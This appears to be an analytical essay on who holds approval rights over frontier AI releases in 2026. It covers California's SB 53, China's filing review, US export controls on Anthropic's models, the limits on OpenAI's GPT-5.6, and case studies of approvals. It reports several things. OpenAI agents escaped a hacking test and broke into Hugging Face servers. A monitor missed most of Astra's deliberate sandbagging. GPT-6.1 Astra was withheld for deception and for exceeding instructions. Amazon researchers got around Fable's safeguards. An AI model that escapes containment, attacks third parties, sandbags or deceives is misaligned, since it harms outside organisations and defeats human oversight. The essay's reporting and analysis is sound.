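Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Hacking, the main danger when Anthropic considered releasing Mythos Preview, therefore fell within that framework but outside the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve certain Risk Reports, but California can enforce that rule as a framework commitment only if Anthropic has also included it in the compliance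 framework.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could therefore break the law by knowingly publishing a false claim that its Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a Risk Report, even though the approval itself was voluntary.

Companies have a good reason to keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal frameworks. They would probably promise less if breaking any ambitious promise carried a legal penalty. But employees, customers and journalists may rely on an approval rule without knowing that it is voluntary. Companies could avoid this by marking which approval rules in their voluntary policies also appear in their legal frameworks.

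### When a Chinese filing works as an approval

China relies much less on what companies promise. In 2023, seven government agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued interim measures on generative AI. Services open to the public in mainland China must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This normally includes general-purpose chatbots.

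In practice, China's regulator reviews generative AI models before their public launch, and companies wait for the result. The algorithm filing itself looks like a notification on paper, because the rules let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts.

The launch of China's first chatbots is good evidence that companies needed permission to release them to the public. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited access to it for months. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect, and several competitors opened theirs on the same day. Companies competing for users would hardly have all waited if they had been free to launch earlier.

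Companies can also fail the review. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were requiring developers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to submit their models for review. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process took months. Because a company could fail, officials in effect held an approval right, not just a right to be notified.

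Chinese administrative law may explain why the procedure is called a filing. The country's licensing law generally does not allow government departments to create new licences through their own rules. Calling the procedure a filing lets the regulator control who enters the market without formally creating a licence. It also makes the regulator's approval right harder to challenge, because a company still waiting may not have received a refusal it could appeal.

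China's review concentrates on what models write. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company had to check at least 1,000 test answers and find at least 90% of them acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer. The standard listed 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. These tests would not show whether a model could sabotage its developer or break into another company's computers.

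The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. An accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, would therefore have happened before the company had to file anything. After launch, the authorities can order a company to suspend its service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

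By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed China's filing process, which weakens the claim that requiring government approval would halt AI releases. But officials could review those services with fixed question banks and pass marks, and nobody has a comparable test of whether an agent is safe to run unsupervised. A Western government that copied the procedure could make companies wait, but it would still need a way to judge the dangers that frontier safety policies mostly address.

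## How the US government gained a say over releases

In June 2026, the US government had Anthropic and OpenAI hold back new models, although no federal law requires a developer to get permission before a release. It issued Anthropic an export-control order backed by criminal penalties but only made a request of OpenAI, which complied.

### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

The government began with voluntary measures. On 5 May, according to EY, the Commerce Department announced agreements that gave its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to several developers' models before release. President Trump built on these agreements on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

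The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners do, so the public may wait longer than a month.

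Companies can decline all of this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had secured the voluntary approach and the 30-day window while others pushed for a mandatory approach. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for companies that stay out, but warn that those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

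The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials can't use that section to require licences, but they can still use powers that Congress gave them in other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves those powers. The order therefore gives developers no immunity from them, in Hohfeld's sense, and it gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its older powers against Anthropic.

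### How Commerce took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards, as were the 5.1 versions that followed in September. Only Fable, which had the stronger safeguards, was open to everyone. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

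The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Although the order formally concerned exports, it had the effect of a recall three days after the release.

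Anthropic complied but objected that the finding was too minor to justify this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. This is a marginal risk argument, and a good one if the tests were sound. But the public has only Anthropic's account of the tests, and the government did not publish the letter or the evidence behind it.

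The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a weakness that worries officials.

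Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Organisations not on the list still needed government approval. Commerce removed the remaining controls on 30 June, after holding a full approval right for 18 days. Fable returned the next day.

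By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW, citing Reuters, reported that Lutnick had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactive work on security problems.

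### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports and binds it immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A person who wilfully breaks export-control law can go to prison for up to 20 years, which explains why Anthropic did not keep its models online while it disputed the letter.

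Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

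Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, although a rule from January 2025 covered model weights. People who type questions into Fable don't receive its weights, and the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks the power now. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including those with no link to intelligence work. Mayer Brown accepts that the danger from foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but calls such a broad licence requirement unprecedented.

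An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls early in the case, which probably left the court little to decide. Such lawsuits are also harder to win than most, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets a company ask a judge to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. A challenger therefore has to show that Commerce lacked the power to act or violated the Constitution, not just that its evidence was weak.

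Kessler testified that Commerce can issue an is-informed letter without formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences. Commerce could therefore impose the licence requirement alone, while a company that applied for a licence would also face review by the other three departments. This makes sense in an emergency, when a delay could be disastrous, but nobody outside Commerce has to confirm that an emergency exists.

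### OpenAI and the "green light"

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

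OpenAI agreed, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording describes notifying the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of about 20 companies and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits.

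OpenAI's own rules don't seem to have required the delay. The company had found that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It cited uncertainty in its tests as a reason for a phased release, but its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. OpenAI said that it was cooperating because this was the "strongest path to broader availability", and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

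On 7 July, after more testing by CAISI, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this the next day, but a White House official disputed it in the same article. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI launched the models on 9 July. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that the company itself had said it received a green light. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials, but he did not describe them.

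The White House official was right about the law. OpenAI had received no order, and Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) noted that Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents wide powers over private industry. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any known rule. But Fable 5 had by then been offline for two weeks, and OpenAI had good reason to wonder whether it too would receive a letter if it refused.

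### A review framework with secret thresholds

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework but would not publish it. The executive order classifies the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ..." an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

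Officials went through the framework with companies the next day, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on that meeting. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Various officials take part in each review and no single office is in charge, so a company that received an unwelcome answer might not know whom to ask for reasons.

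One advantage of this arrangement over the companies' own policies is that the director of the NSA, who has no revenue at stake, decides whether a model is highly capable. Anthropic makes that judgment about its own models. But because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats similar models from rival companies the same way.

The framework may also affect internal deployment. During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework restricts a stage of development that most public rules barely address. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so employees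 might have been using the model for months before the restriction began.

Open-weight models are exempt, although their developers cannot recall them after release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August that they were considering whether to include open-weight models. Some developers of these models dislike the exemption because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

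### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI of every kind. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have frontier safety policies, did not sign.

According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. These roughly match the four jobs that signatories of the EU's code of practice must assign.

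Banks divide the work in a similar way, and their controls work partly because regulators have written down what the controls must achieve. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that the accord's signatories had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

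News reports on the accord don't mention auditors or directors having the right to refuse a release. "Board oversight" is as ambiguous here as it is in the companies' documents. The accord may still change a lot at a company that had promised little. If Elon Musk was right that xAI has no safety department, SpaceX has until the end of the year to create a safety team.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and, in a phrase quoted by Free Press Journal, "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but a signatory could give its promises legal force by copying them into the framework that California requires it to follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press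 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord leaves room for federal legislation later.

### Is this licensing in fact?

Under a licensing system, the law forbids an activity until an official permits it, so an applicant who gets no answer cannot proceed. The American measures of 2026 vary widely in how closely they resemble such a system.

| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | What a company risked by refusing |
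|---|---|---|
| 2 June: executive order on early access | Presidential instructions to agencies, with no duties for companies | Possibly government contracts and early access for its partners |
| 12 June: controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Fines and prison |
| 26 June: limits on the GPT-5.6 preview | None; a request | Unknown, but perhaps an order like Anthropic's |
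| August: review framework | The executive order; voluntary | As for the order, plus a possible use of export controls |
| 29 September: White House accord | None; a voluntary promise | Bad publicity and perhaps stricter legislation |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the steps up to August together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government had decided what standards new models must meet, who could use them first, and when the public could have them. The controls on Anthropic then served as an implicit threat to every other developer. The centre is a liberal think tank, but critics on the right made a similar complaint. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, on a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

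The administration says companies need no permission, which is true of those that have received no letter. It also says the executive order rules out mandatory licensing, but this overstates the order's effect, because the order leaves the export-control powers intact.

Kessler's testimony in July is the best evidence for the critics. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. The path is not really voluntary if companies face a penalty for declining it.

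The threat can work even if the legal case behind it is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week delay would cost a company $50 million and a forced withdrawal $500 million. The company should accept the delay if it thinks refusing has more than a 10% chance of leading to a withdrawal. Even if its lawyers were confident of winning in court, the company would earn nothing from the model in the meantime.

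Anthropic was clearly under a licence requirement from 12 to 30 June, and in practice this covered its American customers too. OpenAI's position came close to licensing, because it waited for officials to agree. The claim that a permanent system exists is less certain, because it rests mainly on two releases within a month, and many companies with less advanced models will probably never go through a review. The government also has no duty to examine any model, as it would under a real licensing system, so a dangerous one could reach the public because officials were busy or had not heard of it.

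A real licensing system would also treat companies better in some ways. Applicants can usually read the criteria, learn why they were refused, and appeal. OpenAI made changes to meet unpublished standards, and neither the company nor the government has explained those changes.

### Should the government have an emergency power?

Many critics of the June order think the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic took much the same position on the day it lost its models, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments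 through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

One reason to want a statute is the fear that officials will abuse their say over releases. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a company whose rival the president's family has invested in. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February over whether it was a risk to the military's supply chain, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this speculation, although OpenAI received gentler treatment.

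A second reason is that an unpredictable power can damage what it is meant to protect. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that customers and allies who can't rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They asked which laws the administration would use to restrict models, and whether companies would get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, and an appeal. They also asked how officials record the changes they informally ask developers to make. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a June letter to Lutnick, had already asked about the wider consequences of using export controls this way.

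The main argument for leaving things as they are is speed. Hacking tools can spread within hours, part of the evidence may be secret, and Congress can't foresee what the next model will do. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

A statute could allow for this by letting officials act first and justify themselves afterwards. When a federal judge grants a restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under the same limit, Commerce would have had to defend its order by 26 June, and Anthropic could have shown the judge that other models found the same flaws. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy need not prevent review. But they usually defer to the government on national security, and few could assess a jailbreak without expert help. Court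 review would probably stop only the weakest or most political orders. It would also make officials write down their reasons, which might prevent some bad orders.

### Proposals for an explicit power to block

Amodei's November 2026 plan goes further than an emergency power over releases. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading developers, put evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both measures would apply before a release, at the stages where the Hugging Face break-in happened and where Anthropic expects the greatest danger of sabotage.

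According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, since established companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than start-ups can. Nolan reports that smaller developers have a similar worry about the framework Sacks helped keep voluntary, because a few dominant companies discussed it with the government in private. A published law would at least let those developers see the rules and argue about them.

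OpenAI has asked for a predictable process more than for a government veto. In June it wanted a "repeatable process" for releases, and Altman said in July that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Its proposed federal framework would override the state laws on frontier AI. If Congress overrode those laws without replacing the duty to follow a published safety framework, keeping a promise to get the safety officer's approval could become voluntary again for companies.

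Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, had reached Congress by August. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal oversight system. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. This is nearly the opposite of the executive order, which lets the NSA decide what is covered. The NSA knows far more about hacking than most civilian agencies do, but it is used to keeping its reasons secret. The Center for American Progress describes both bills as early attempts at the guardrails it wants.

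In November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a power to block releases. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then, while the export-control powers that Commerce used in June stay in force.

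## Cases in which approval rights were tested

The public rarely learns of cases in which one party wanted to go ahead and another had the right to object. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, partly because former employees, journalists and a lawsuit have exposed more of its decisions than those of its rivals.

| Case | Who held the formal right | Who acted | What happened | How firm the evidence is |
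|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | A joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board | Microsoft | The test began before the board had reviewed it | Reported; Microsoft denied part of it, then confirmed it |
| Dismissal of OpenAI's CEO, 2023 | OpenAI's board | The board, then the staff and Microsoft | He returned within five days | Documented; the reasons are disputed |
| OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Management; the rights of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) over tests are unclear | OpenAI executives | The tests continued, and agents broke into another company | Break-in documented; ignored warnings reported |
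| OpenAI's preparedness team, July 2026 | Management | Management | Its work now sits in several teams | Reorganisation agreed; "disbanded" disputed |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | The CEO or a designate; the SSC could halt the release | OpenAI's "leadership" | A delay, then a phased release | Documented, except for the SSC's part |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | As for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No release | Documented, except for who refused |
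| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear, because Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction | Anthropic | Access for selected partners only | Documented, except for who approved it |

### The test in India

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. After the article appeared, he confirmed that it had, and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

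OpenAI's directors didn't know about the test either. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), one of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway. The directors had just finished a six-hour meeting at which neither the CEO, Sam Altman, nor the president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned the test.

Microsoft was able to start the test without the board's approval, although approval is supposed to come first. The board approved the test later, so it acted as a reviewer, and a refusal could at most have ended a test that had already reached the public.

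### The five days in 2023

A year later, on 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the strongest right they had and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. The dispute also endangered a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

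The directors had the power to dismiss the CEO but could not make the staff stay, and without staff the company would have had no models for them to oversee.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety approvals than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four, has since said that he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Both accounts could be true. Even if no particular release led to the dismissal, a board can't judge releases if it can't trust what the CEO tells it.

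### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's most serious known failure of 2026 happened during testing, before there was a release to approve. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the New York Times report of 29 September, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

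The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols relies on the accounts of the employees, who spoke anonymously. 杨 (2026) gives the company's response in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster.

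OpenAI has since confirmed part of what worried the two employees. In August, it said it had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered all other work in which models used tools.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test called ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model that OpenAI had not named. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they executed their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected an AI agent, but did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until the week of 20 July, as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports.

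It is unclear who could have stopped the test. Employees told the Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives release decisions to the CEO or a designate, but this test was not a release. The two employees who raised the alarm had no formal role in the decision and could only email their concerns.

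Better monitoring might not have been enough, because OpenAI's responders noticed suspicious activity on 27 June and let the test continue. The company conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". At the time, a test could continue unless somebody made the case for stopping it. In August OpenAI introduced a 30-minute rule that reversed this default for serious alerts, so somebody now has to make the case for continuing.

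Based on later testing, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Its approval process required those safeguards for customers, but nobody required them for the test.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and outside experts asked whether it had also rated the models too low. A model is Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A Critical rating could have triggered OpenAI's duty to halt development. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a real company that nobody had told them to attack. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if the break-in didn't make the models Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how its threshold worked. OpenAI could answer that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that one successful attack by several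 models doesn't show what any one of them can do.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, an independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI has told the public far more about this failure than about any release it has approved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had also disclosed that models had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' networks.

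### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these research leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The remaining dispute is largely about whether people who work in different teams but report to the same executive still count as a team.

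The change did not transfer any approval rights. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could still make recommendations, and the CEO could still accept or reject them, but they may have known less when doing so. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture. A team that has seen all the evidence on a model can object to the whole release, whereas a biologist and a security specialist might each find their own part acceptable and miss a problem that involves both.

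OpenAI could reply that Jain holds it, and that specialists who work alongside the researchers they assess will learn about problems sooner. That is plausible, but the arrangement depends heavily on one executive. OpenAI also had little time to test it before having to decide, about a week after the reported change, whether Astra was too dangerous to keep developing as before.

### Who approved GPT-6 Astra

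After OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The delay therefore seems to have been OpenAI's own decision, unlike the limits on GPT-5.6 in June.

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it attributed both the rating and its confidence in the safeguards only to "we". In the system card it published two days later, OpenAI wrote that an internal report had informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. So the SAG advised and leadership decided, as the framework prescribes. OpenAI doesn't say which leader decided, and it doesn't quote the recommendation, which may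 have come with conditions.

The SSC's role is unknown. OpenAI doesn't mention the committee in its 1 September announcement or in the safety overview that accompanied the release. Under the agreement with California's attorney general, the committee could have halted the launch, and the company may have needed its approval. The committee may well have reviewed Astra and agreed to the launch, or even asked for some of the delay. The chair's testimony about two earlier delays dates from May, so it doesn't show what the committee did in this case.

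Much more is public about the evidence. In one lab test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without hints. After 29 hours, Astra produced an attack that worked on a version without some of the browser's normal protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-style software and hardware challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used the lack of such an attack to argue for a High rating, but it chose Critical, which is good evidence that it applied this threshold cautiously.

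The evidence on the safeguards was more mixed. OpenAI had built a copy of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and placed tempting targets around it. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra was better at hiding its behavior when told to. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed both models to give wrong answers on purpose and evade detection. A monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret.

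The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Because of limited time, the institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A careful person could have approved Astra on this evidence or asked for a few more weeks. An approver outside management might have waited for the British tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that management had already delayed the model for several weeks, first because of the break-in and then to check that the launch was safe. Each further week would have cost the company more, while members of a safety committee would have had much less to lose by waiting.

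The terms of the release lowered the stakes. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For other users, it added a monitor that can pause or end a task when the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

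In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% with access to Daybreak Blue. Whoever decides which organisations may join Daybreak Blue therefore also holds an important approval right, and exercises it long after the launch.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October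 and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

OpenAI held back a commercially attractive model that had a launch date, and gave safety as its reason. This is the clearest refusal on record at a frontier developer. A company that always finds its safeguards sufficient would have been more likely to restrict the model and launch it anyway.

It isn't clear who refused the release. Jain explained the decision, but the framework doesn't give the head of safety a veto. Altman may have decided after the SAG advised against a release, he may have delegated the decision to Jain, or the SSC may have used its power to halt the launch. The case shows that the CEO can be cautious if Altman overruled a reluctant product team, or that OpenAI has a working check on an incautious CEO if the SSC overruled him.

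Altman had made a similar choice in July 2025, when he postponed an open-weight model days before its planned launch to allow more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI published the weights less than four weeks later. Unlike the 2026 refusal, the 2025 delay can be attributed to a specific person.

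### How Anthropic chose who could use Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, a more restrictive choice than OpenAI made with Astra. It created Project Glasswing to give the model to companies and other organisations that could use it to fix flaws in important software. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic chose those partners itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back, so the policy had no rules for choosing them, and neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve the list. Anthropic has said only that the company as a whole made the decision.

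The choice had commercial consequences, because a software company with early access could repair its products before its competitors. Amazon and Google are both large investors in Anthropic, but their inclusion doesn't show favouritism, because they run much of the world's computing infrastructure and almost anyone would have included them. Still, a smaller company that Anthropic left out would have more reason to trust the decision if somebody without a financial interest had approved it.

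Anthropic also had to enforce the decision, since a right to approve access is only as effective as the security controls that enforce it. Bloomberg reported later in April that a small group of unauthorised users had accessed the model through a third-party vendor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

In June, export controls gave the US government an approval right over who could use Anthropic's Mythos 5. The right lasted 18 days.

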